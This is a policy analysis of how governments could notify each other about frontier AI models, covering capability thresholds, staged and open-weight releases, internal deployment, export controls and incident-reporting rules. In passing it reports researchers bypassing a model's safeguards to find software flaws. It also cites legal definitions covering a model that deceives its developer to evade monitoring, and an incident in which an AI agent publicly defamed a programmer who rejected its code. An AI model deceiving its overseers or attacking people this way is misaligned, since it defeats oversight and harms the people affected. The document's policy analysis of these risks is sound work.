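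Suppose AI tools let a company make two and a half years' normal progress in one year. The company would have crossed Anthropic's research threshold, which requires a doubling, but would be well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind's wording gives no number, so its staff would have to decide whether two and a half times is "substantially" faster.

The companies' biology thresholds differ in similar ways. OpenAI would class a model as Critical if it could run laboratory equipment and make a known, regulated agent with no human involved. Anthropic would place the same model above its lower threshold at most, because the agent is not novel. OpenAI also compares a model's help with what people could do using the tools of 2021. For its higher threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A foreign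 government that learned only that a model had crossed "the biology threshold" would not know what the model could do.

The definitions also change. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February 2026, clarified the research threshold in April and revised the novel weapons threshold in May. Until the February rewrite, its higher biology threshold covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, which is closer to what a rival government would worry about than the current reference to a well-funded team. A treaty that simply borrowed companies' thresholds would let each company change its government's obligations.

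### When other governments could have been told

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model publicly. The model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic shared it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could protect their systems. The project has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

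If the US government knew about the model, it could have told other governments at any point between the company's discovery and the announcement. A useful notice would have stated that an American company had a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software, that the company was withholding it, and that suppliers would soon issue many urgent repairs. The notice would have had to omit the flaws themselves, since any recipient could exploit them. It would not have calmed Beijing much, because it would have raised the question of whether American intelligence agencies were using the model, which no notice could settle. A rule based on the developer's own list of thresholds would probably also have missed the event, since Anthropic has no threshold for cyber abilities.

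OpenAI gave more warning with Astra. In August it said that the model might reach the Critical level, and it delayed parts of development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It confirmed the finding on 1 September and released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). If only confirmed crossings required notice, other governments would have had two days' warning before release. A notice of a probable crossing could have gone out weeks earlier, and it would have revealed very little more than OpenAI had already made public.

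Notice of a developer's first crossing is much more useful than notice of each later one, as the biology judgements illustrate. Anthropic's September 2026 system card treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold, but Anthropic had already treated Opus 4 the same way in 2025. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed that threshold. Other governments would have learned nothing new from a notice about Opus 5.5. A notice would have been useful in mid-2025, when Anthropic could not rule out the ability and OpenAI said its own models were approaching the High level for biology.

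A strict rule would have required no notice for Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic placed it below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's judgement is probably right, because the model was only modestly better than the last. He is less sure about a later model that works around the weaknesses experts now see, and doubts the present method would catch that change in advance. If it did not, the developer would release the model as usual, and other governments would get no notice until someone discovered what it could do.

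Mythos 5.2 may have been a better candidate for notice of a jump in capability. METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the release, and judged the model "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users get Mythos.) That left time to tell other governments, but telling them would have revealed a company's unreleased progress to rivals when METR had found no listed danger and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

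The AI research threshold is numerical, but there was still disagreement about whether models had crossed it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

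*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's own later estimate of the speed-up is about two, but that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed by November. The US government would have had to send a notice in August if the rule covered plausible crossings, but would have had nothing to send if it required a firm finding.

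### The case for capability triggers, and the objections

A capability threshold is based on the dangerous abilities that other states have reason to fear, and it stays valid as algorithms improve. A laboratory that reached the Critical cyber level with 10^24 FLOP would cross the same threshold as one that needed 10^26 FLOP.

This argument is weakest for small developers, because a start-up or university group with no expert testers might build a dangerous model without finding out. A rule could therefore use compute or developer size to determine who must test, and the test results to determine who must give notice. WHO's rules are similar in that countries must assess many more events than they report.

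Developers also learn a model's capabilities late, but whether that is too late depends on what the notice is for. Testing comes after much of the training, which is too late to warn a rival that a powerful model is on the way. It usually comes before release, which leaves time to prepare for misuse. Anthropic also promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. Anthropic's home government could pass that news on, although a month is a long time to wait if someone steals the model.

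A harder problem is that the developer measures its own model. It pays for the tests, chooses when to stop testing and may face new safeguards and delays if the result is positive. Outside testers help only partly. METR stated that its work on Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR does publish disagreements, however. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report, it concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

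The pressure to deny a crossing may have eased a little. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company turned some of its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Critics could fairly say this weakens the policy, but it helps notification because a company has less reason to deny a crossing if admitting it has fewer consequences. Having to notify a rival government would add a new reason to deny it.

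Other states cannot see from outside when a model crosses a threshold. Once a company releases a model, foreign experts can test it themselves, but by then they no longer need the notice. If the company withholds the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the recipients of the notice must rely on claims by the company and the organisations it chose to give access. To frighten a rival, a government could also announce a capability that none of its models had.

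Finally, the evidence that a model has crossed a threshold may be the most sensitive information a developer has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could still publish its conclusion. A notice between governments could also give only the conclusion, but the recipient would then have little reason to believe it. A rival would still learn from such a notice that the ability is achievable.

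### Shared thresholds between countries

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have come closest to a common list. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines for AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The scientists asked governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, but only with national authorities.

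The Venice statement of September 2024 added early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that show a model may be close to a red line. It also proposed an international body to ensure that states adopt basic measures, including disclosure. In July 2025 the Shanghai statement called for verifiable red lines and for national safety authorities to share information about risks. None of the three calls for one government to tell another when a particular model crosses a line. The Venice and Shanghai proposals could accommodate such a duty, but they do not specify what a government would have to disclose or when.

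Companies and governments have worked on thresholds too. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and Anthropic now recommends that countries harmonise their rules and standards of evidence. These efforts concern how developers and regulators should act within their own countries.

MacCarthy and Schonander oppose negotiating red lines in the talks between the United States and China for now, and would instead have experts compare how each side tests for risks. They suggest that the two sides might also promise to contact each other outside scheduled meetings about an "extraordinary or urgent development". A model like Mythos would seem to qualify, although they do not say so. Karson and Koh propose an alert channel for urgent incidents only, so a new ability that nobody has yet misused would not trigger it. They also want regular non-emergency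 exchanges to keep the channel working, and these exchanges could include reports of threshold crossings.

A duty to notify could build on these ideas. The parties would agree on a short list of abilities in their own words, and each would require its large developers to test every new model against the list before using it internally and again before release. If a developer or a government tester concluded that a model had a listed ability, or could not rule it out, the developer's home government would inform the other parties within a week. Each country would give notice of a particular ability only once. The notice would include the ability, the date of the judgement, whether the finding was firm or only possible, and whether the developer planned to release the model.

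If worded broadly enough, such a rule would probably have produced three American notices in 2026: one in April for cyber abilities, one in June for a possible ability to help with novel weapons, and one in August for a possible doubling of research speed. It would not have produced one for Opus 5.5. Three notices a year are few enough for a foreign ministry to take each one seriously.

Jumps in capability are harder to use as triggers in a treaty. The parties would have to agree on an index and a trend, and a notice that a model was six months ahead of the trend would mainly show rivals which country was leading. A government could still use jumps domestically by requiring new tests whenever a model scores far above the trend. It would keep the scores within the country and notify other states only if the tests found a listed ability.

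## Releases, open weights and internal use as triggers

A developer chooses the day its staff start using a new model, the day customers get it and, if it publishes the weights, the day anyone can download them. It can give prior notice of all of these, which is harder for dangerous abilities because testers find them at unpredictable moments. People often call all of these events "deployment", but they look very different to a foreign government. A treaty could define them like this:

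- A release happens when a developer first lets anyone outside the company use a model for their own purposes. Giving the model to testers does not count.
- An open-weight publication happens when anyone can first download a model's weights without asking for individual permission.
- An internal deployment begins when the developer's staff, or AI agents working for them, first use a model for work other than training and testing that model.

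### Hard cases

The table applies these definitions to cases where it is unclear whether a notice is due. A "listed ability" is one on the parties' agreed list of dangerous abilities.

| Case | Notice due? |
|---|---|
| A developer gives a model to selected partners only | Yes, before the first partner gets it, with an update before everyone else does |
| A developer changes a model but keeps its name | Only if the change adds a listed ability or weakens a safeguard |
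| A user fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result | Only if the new version has a listed ability that the original lacked |
| A third party reposts weights that are already public | No |
| A third party publishes weights that the developer kept private | Yes, an alert as soon as the developer or a government finds out |
| Only the developer's own researchers use the model | Yes, as an internal deployment |

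Project Glasswing is a release under this definition, because its partners use Anthropic's Mythos models for their own defensive work. If only general availability counted, Mythos would never have triggered a notice. Some governments could then hear about a new model from partners in their countries while others, including China's, heard nothing. Notifying every party before the first partner gets access would remove that difference.

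If giving a model to any outside user is a notifiable event, that includes giving it to the developer's own government. No state is likely to announce that its intelligence agency has a new model. The nuclear accident convention leaves out nuclear weapons, and a treaty on AI would probably have to leave out government users.

Companies can also change what a model will do for users without retraining it. Claude Fable 5 differs from Claude Mythos 5 only in its stronger safeguards, which include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic could turn Fable into something close to Mythos by removing the safeguards, and the change would not trigger a compute or capability threshold. A release notice should therefore cover the safeguards as well as the model. In June 2026 Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 without changing the model's name. The change made the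 model harder to misuse and Anthropic announced it, so other governments would not have needed a notice.

Fine-tuned versions are too numerous for a notice of each one to be useful. By March 2026, users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Most variants only adapt a model to a language or a task. Some remove its refusals, which anyone with the weights can do fairly cheaply. The notice for the original model should therefore describe what that model can do without its safeguards.

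Sometimes a third party publishes weights that a developer meant to keep private. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them on 4chan. Meta could not have given prior notice of the leak. Theft of weights is better treated as a serious incident. When a developer publishes its own weights, its home government should send the notice, even if the files are on a foreign website. Moonshot AI, for example, is in Beijing, but like many Chinese companies it posts its models on Hugging Face, which is in New York.

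### What two weeks or thirty days would be worth

Foreign governments learn about a public release from the news on the day it happens, so a notice only gives them time to prepare. Most releases, such as a cheaper chatbot, require no preparation.

Lead time matters most when a model is good at finding software flaws. With two weeks' notice, a government could warn the operators of power grids, banks and hospitals, press them to install available fixes, and put security staff on call. Urgent repairs take about that long. A 2019 directive gave US federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix other serious ones. With 30 days' notice, a government could also use models already on the market to search its own software for flaws. It might find a good part of what the new model could find, though not everything.

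A month would help much less against biological misuse. In that time, a government could ask companies that make DNA to order to check their customers more carefully, but it could not develop a vaccine or build up a stockpile.

Access to a model is more useful to a government than notice of its release date. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so British officials could judge for themselves how concerned to be. A rival government would receive only a short written notice.

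Release dates are also commercially sensitive, since a competitor that learns one can bring its own launch forward. American companies have already bargained over how long their own government gets with a model before release. A May 2026 draft of the US executive order on frontier models allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30. A notice to foreign governments would reveal much less than access to the model does, but companies would trust the recipients less. Because release dates often slip, notices could give a window, as notices of missile launches do, so that a delay of a few days would not require a correction.

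### Publishing the weights

Because nobody can recall published weights, lead time is worth more before an open-weight publication than before other releases.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Xinhua reports that the evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite its size, many groups could afford to run it, including criminal ones. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit on 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At two dollars an hour per chip, that costs $70 an hour, and somewhat more in practice because the chips also need working memory.

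Before publishing a model, a developer could use it to look for flaws in widely used software and report them to the suppliers, or give defenders access for a month first. This would follow the Glasswing approach but end with publication. It would help only where operators install the repairs, and hospitals and small utilities are often slow to do so.

Companies already give some warning without a treaty. For example, Alibaba released a preview of Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, and announced that it would soon publish the weights. A proper notice would add a date and a statement of whether the model has any listed ability.

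Open-weight publication is the best suited of these events to notification. The developer knows the exact date in advance, anyone can verify the publication, and a notice reveals little because the model will soon be public.

### Models in use only inside the company

At any moment, the strongest models are usually ones that only their developers can use. The think tank IFP describes why this could matter more in future. If a company automates much of its research, the gap between the models it uses itself and those it sells could widen, giving it an advantage in business or in cyber operations. A rough calculation shows how fast. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can do, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months. If a company holds a model back, its staff work with a model ahead of the public one by a factor of

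2^(months held back ÷ months per doubling).

| Model held back for | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 8 times |

The two-month column is hypothetical. IFP found that, as of August 2026, Anthropic's own measurements showed a faster trend since the Mythos models, but measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

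Other governments would therefore have good reason to want notice of internal deployments, but internal deployment is a poor trigger because outsiders cannot see it and it has no clear start. A few engineers may try out a half-trained version weeks before the whole company has it. A treaty could set a threshold, such as access by 100 staff, but a company could give access to 99 and let each run hundreds of AI agents. A second condition could cover agents that work on the company's research without a person approving each step. Companies that routinely use agents this way would meet that condition with almost every new version.

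If ten companies each put a new version into internal use every month, requiring notice each time would produce 120 notices a year, most of them unimportant. A rule could instead require notice only for a model clearly stronger than anything the company has released, but the leading companies nearly always have such a model, and other governments already assume this. An informative notice would have to include how much stronger the model is, which a company would be very reluctant to let a rival state know.

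Internal deployment works better as a deadline for capability tests than as a trigger itself. A company would have to finish the tests before deploying a model internally, and would give notice only if they found a listed ability. This catches the dangerous cases, though it would not warn a rival that the company was pulling ahead.

### What governments already hear about

Governments can only pass on what they know, and existing rules tell them much more about releases than about internal use.

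California's SB 53 is the most specific about internal use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. Like the yearly forms under the Biological Weapons Convention, these summaries follow a schedule, so starting an internal deployment does not trigger one. The office may pass them to the federal government but does not have to. The law's compute threshold also excludes most of the Claude models of 2026. Developers must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model by the day they release it. Access for evaluation does not count as a release, but access for a partner's own use does, so a staged release like Glasswing would qualify if the model were large enough.

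The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a safety report to the Commission's AI Office by the time a model goes on the European market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. The Commission may therefore learn of internal use only after it has gone on for months. The Act is less clear about models that never reach the market. Its preamble exempts models used only for internal processes that do not affect customers or people's rights, but it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

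In the United States the main rule is President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified process that measures cyber abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to give the model to other trusted partners. Because this access comes before the first outside partner receives the model, officials would hear about staged releases as well as public ones. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

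The administration set out the details in an unpublished framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models and that the government encouraged companies to submit models close to release. The framework would therefore reveal little about early internal use. Axios also reports that employees would have limited access to a model during review. If that includes the developer's own staff, the framework would briefly restrict internal deployment too. The companies that attended the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Foreign governments do not know which models it covers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has separate agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to CSIS.

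Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have required companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. Official guidance for the assessment concentrates on harmful or politically sensitive content, so passing it is weak evidence of whether a model can find software flaws. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal use.

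### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but a company would need permission to deploy a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad. Licensing would be simpler for open-source exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

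The ministries would ban some exports altogether, including core technologies of large models trained on important sensitive national data and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

Going by practice so far, the first publication of a model's weights seems to need registration despite the exemption for public technology, while later copying does not. A company might argue that its own publication is exempt as soon as it happens, because publishing the weights makes the model public. But since 16 October, exporters have had to register certain transfers in advance while the government finishes the rules. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek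 and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

If this continues, the Chinese government will know about planned open-weight publications before they happen. That completes the first step of notification, from developer to home government, for the event that most needs advance notice. The US has no equivalent because its framework excludes open models.

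### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released its frontier model Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop any foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

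The government acted after hearing that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. The letter to Anthropic did not give these details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the bypass a narrow problem that did not justify recalling the model. It later tested older and weaker models and found that many of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names the models it tested, so others can check the findings.

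The order was also legally novel. Lawyers at Mayer Brown point out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had long held that using software remotely was not an export. The letter relied partly on the risk that a model might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to all foreigners worldwide. A customer with staff in Canada sued.

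On 26 June the government let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that month under similar limits. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to vetted partners. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations and was still discussing access for other partners, including foreign ones.

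Prior notice of the release would have changed little for the US government, which had helped test the safeguards before launch. Officials received the information that alarmed them after the launch, and a notice sent in May could not have contained it. Prior notice would also have told other governments little about the danger, because they had known since Anthropic's April announcement that a Mythos model could find unknown software flaws.

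A duty to notify might have helped indirectly. If Washington had been required to give other governments two weeks' notice, the officials responsible for testing, export controls and diplomacy would have had to agree on a position before 9 June. They might then have settled how serious a bypass had to be before they would stop a release. But the president had signed the executive order only a week earlier, and agencies had 60 days to design the framework under it, so they could easily have sent a routine notice and still intervened on 12 June.

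Notice of the withdrawal would have been more useful. Foreign companies lost a model they had started to use, and other governments could not tell why from public information. The model might have been more dangerous than Anthropic had admitted, or the United States might have wanted to keep its abilities for itself. A short message on 12 June could have explained that researchers had found a way around a safeguard, that officials knew of no attack, and that the suspension was temporary. Recipients might have doubted the message, but they could have compared it with later events. A government-ordered withdrawal is a good candidate for notification because it is public, it has an exact date, and the government that orders it knows first.

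The order also shows the limits of acting after release. It could stop people from using Fable 5 because Anthropic ran the model on machines it controlled, but it could do nothing about the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people had already downloaded.

### Whether the burden would fall on China

A duty to give notice before publishing open weights would apply mainly to China, because most of its leading models are open and most American ones are closed. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, according to Xinhua. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using talks on AI risk to press China to restrict open models, because Beijing would see it as an indirect attempt to hold back its industry. A notice alone is not a restriction, but a required 30-day wait before publishing is a small one, and Chinese companies compete partly by publishing quickly.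 A rival government could also use the 30 days to press websites not to host the model.

A symmetric rule could address this by also covering internal deployment, where American companies lead and would carry much of the burden. The rule would look fair but have a serious weakness, because China could not check whether American companies complied. Anyone can see whether a Chinese company published weights without notice, but nobody in Beijing can see whether an American company has started using a model internally.

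Later releases would reduce the problem, because documents from the company and outside testers often show how long a released model had already existed. If a treaty required notice of internal deployment, Beijing could compare those dates with the notices it had received, and any pattern of missing notices would show up over a year or two. This would not work for models that companies never release, which may be the ones Beijing most wants to know about.

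China could still accept starting with open weights if the burden were small. Its companies already have to register, and a two-week notice would add little. The duty would also cover American open models, which the US government encourages, and Washington would have to create a way to receive advance notice of them. China may be moving away from full openness. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If they do, the two countries' leading models will be more alike in how open they are, which will weaken the objection to a rule on open weights, but the rule will also cover fewer of the strongest models.

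## Serious incidents as a trigger

Developers choose when to train and release a model, but not when it is stolen or malfunctions. Governments can only alert each other to such events afterwards, and they have to agree on a definition without knowing what the next incident will look like. The EU, California and New York have all passed laws that require developers to report incidents, but their definitions differ, so an event that must be reported in the EU may not have to be reported in California.

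### What counts as an incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

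Under the EU AI Act, a single death counts as a serious incident, however the AI system caused it, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for "serious" harm. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report within 15 days of learning of an incident, within 10 if someone has died, and within two if it has disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty to report "without undue delay". For companies that sign it, the EU's Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for this duty: two days for disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as stolen weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other harms.

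California's SB 53 looks at what the model did as well as the result. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
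- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law's large numerical thresholds are in its definition of "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

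The other kinds of incident do not require 50 casualties, which leads to odd results. If a model escaped its developer's control and injured one person, the developer would have to report it. If a terrorist used a model's advice to make a nerve agent that killed 40 people, the developer probably would not have to report it, because the developer had not lost control of the model and nobody had stolen the weights.

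A California developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now follows California's definition of an incident and has the same 24-hour rule. Its ordinary deadline is 72 hours, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

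*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the broadest definition. It defines an AI incident as any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not is an AI hazard. These definitions are meant for classifying events and create no duty to report them.

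Karson and Koh's definition for their voluntary channel is much narrower. An event must need an urgent large-scale response and involve malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour that "endangers human life or property". Because harm need not have occurred, stolen weights could qualify on the day of the theft.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes defining incidents by the developer's own safety claims. Before release, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case would be an incident, which the developer would have to report to its government within 24 hours. For example, a case might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit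 software flaws. If such a person then did so with the model's help, that would be an incident, even if no one suffered a loss. This definition avoids arguments during a crisis about what "serious" means, but a developer that makes vague claims will have few incidents to report.

| Definition | Harm required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | One death, or another listed serious outcome | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems; "without undue delay" for the largest general-purpose models |
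| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophe; none if the model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| OECD incident | Any harm of a listed kind | None |
| OECD hazard | None, if harm was plausible | None |
| Karson and Koh | None, if life or property is in danger | None, voluntary |
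| Ortega | None, if the event weakens a safety claim | 24 hours |

None of the legal definitions would work well for notices between countries. The EU's is too broad, since it covers a faulty diagnostic tool that kills one patient in Lyon, which the Chinese government doesn't need to know about. California's is too narrow, because in most cases somebody has to be hurt before the developer needs to report.

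### Eight questions and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues derived their eight criteria by comparing the EU and California rules, as they stood in April 2026, with escalation rules for nuclear safety, aviation, health, finance and cybersecurity. They then turned the criteria into a flowchart. An official answers its questions in order until an answer determines whether to escalate the incident, send other countries an alert, or discard it.

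1. Was AI a causal factor? If nobody can tell yet, the incident stays in the process while investigators find out.
2. Do the rules exclude the field in which the system was working, such as defence? The draft excludes none.
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, have its weights been stolen, or has its developer lost control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a cause with others in the past 30 to 90 days? If so, judge their harm together.
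5. Has the harm reached one of the top two levels on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has the harm reached a second country, or will stopping it require action abroad? If so, escalate.
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that could have been severe and could recur in other developers' systems? If so, send an alert.

In the original, the fifth question has two parts, covering the type of harm and then its severity. The team tried the flowchart on ten cases. It escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three.

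| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of serious mental distress | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign in several countries | Escalate |
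| Pro-Kremlin websites planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| An AI agent publicly defamed a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin; AI's role was unknown | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly chose targets using AI with little human review | Discard |
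| OpenAI did not tell police about a user's violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard |

The method worked best for single events with a clear beginning, such as the espionage campaign. It gave less certain results when harm was spread over many small events. The paper explains the escalation of the Grok case in two ways, once by the severity of the total harm and once by the images' spread across borders. The severity scale relies on measures such as casualties and financial loss, so it doesn't capture humiliation or distress well.

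In their summary *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado trace missed incidents to three features of existing rules. Some rules require confirmed harm, which a developer may never see. Some judge every incident on its own, so a million minor harms never count as one serious incident. Others use legal wording that nobody can apply quickly. To decide whether an event infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", an engineer would first need a list of those obligations.

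The tests also exposed a gap in the coverage of military uses. The Israeli case would have been the gravest of the ten, but the team discarded it under a military exclusion. The team's second question contains no such exclusion. The paper suggests that officials could refer such cases to defence channels instead. States that keep military AI out of a notification agreement, as they kept nuclear weapons out of the accident convention, would need a similar arrangement.

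The eight questions seem a sensible way for governments to sort incidents. But all except the third are too demanding for an official who has to send a notice within a day, because answers about severity, spread and permanence often take weeks and depend on data that developers hold.

### Alerts before anyone is hurt

Gomez and colleagues would escalate three kinds of event immediately, without waiting for harm:

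- a model has provided expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone has taken the weights of a model that would seriously help people misuse it once its safeguards were gone, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained
- a developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down an AI system or a network of AI agents

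They argue that waiting is a mistake when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. The list of diseases that must always be reported rests on similar reasoning, since a single case of smallpox is enough to require notification.

The rules differ widely on stolen weights. Suppose thieves copy a model on 1 March and the developer finds out on 4 March. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory would report by 9 March. Under SB 53, it would have to report only once the theft had led to death or injury, and it might never learn of that harm. New York's 72-hour clock starts only with an incident that meets the same definition. If the thieves sold the model to criminals in Brazil who used it to empty bank accounts, the developer might never have to report the theft in either state. If the theft itself were reportable, the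 US government could warn Brazil's government in the first week.

The wording of all three triggers needs work. A developer that publishes its weights cannot shut down the copies, so the loss-of-control trigger, read literally, would require an escalation every time weights were published. The rule should apply only to systems that the developer meant to keep under control. "Expert-level assistance" is also hard to recognise, since a chatbot's answer may repeat a textbook. California excludes information available in substantially similar form from sources other than AI models, and a treaty could do the same.

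A thief may also work for a government that would receive the notice. Karson and Koh would handle incidents clearly attributed to a state through other channels, but in the first days after a theft, the victim often does not know who was responsible. Every party could still receive the same notice, which would state that a model with certain abilities had been stolen but not how the thieves got in. A government behind the theft would learn little from it.

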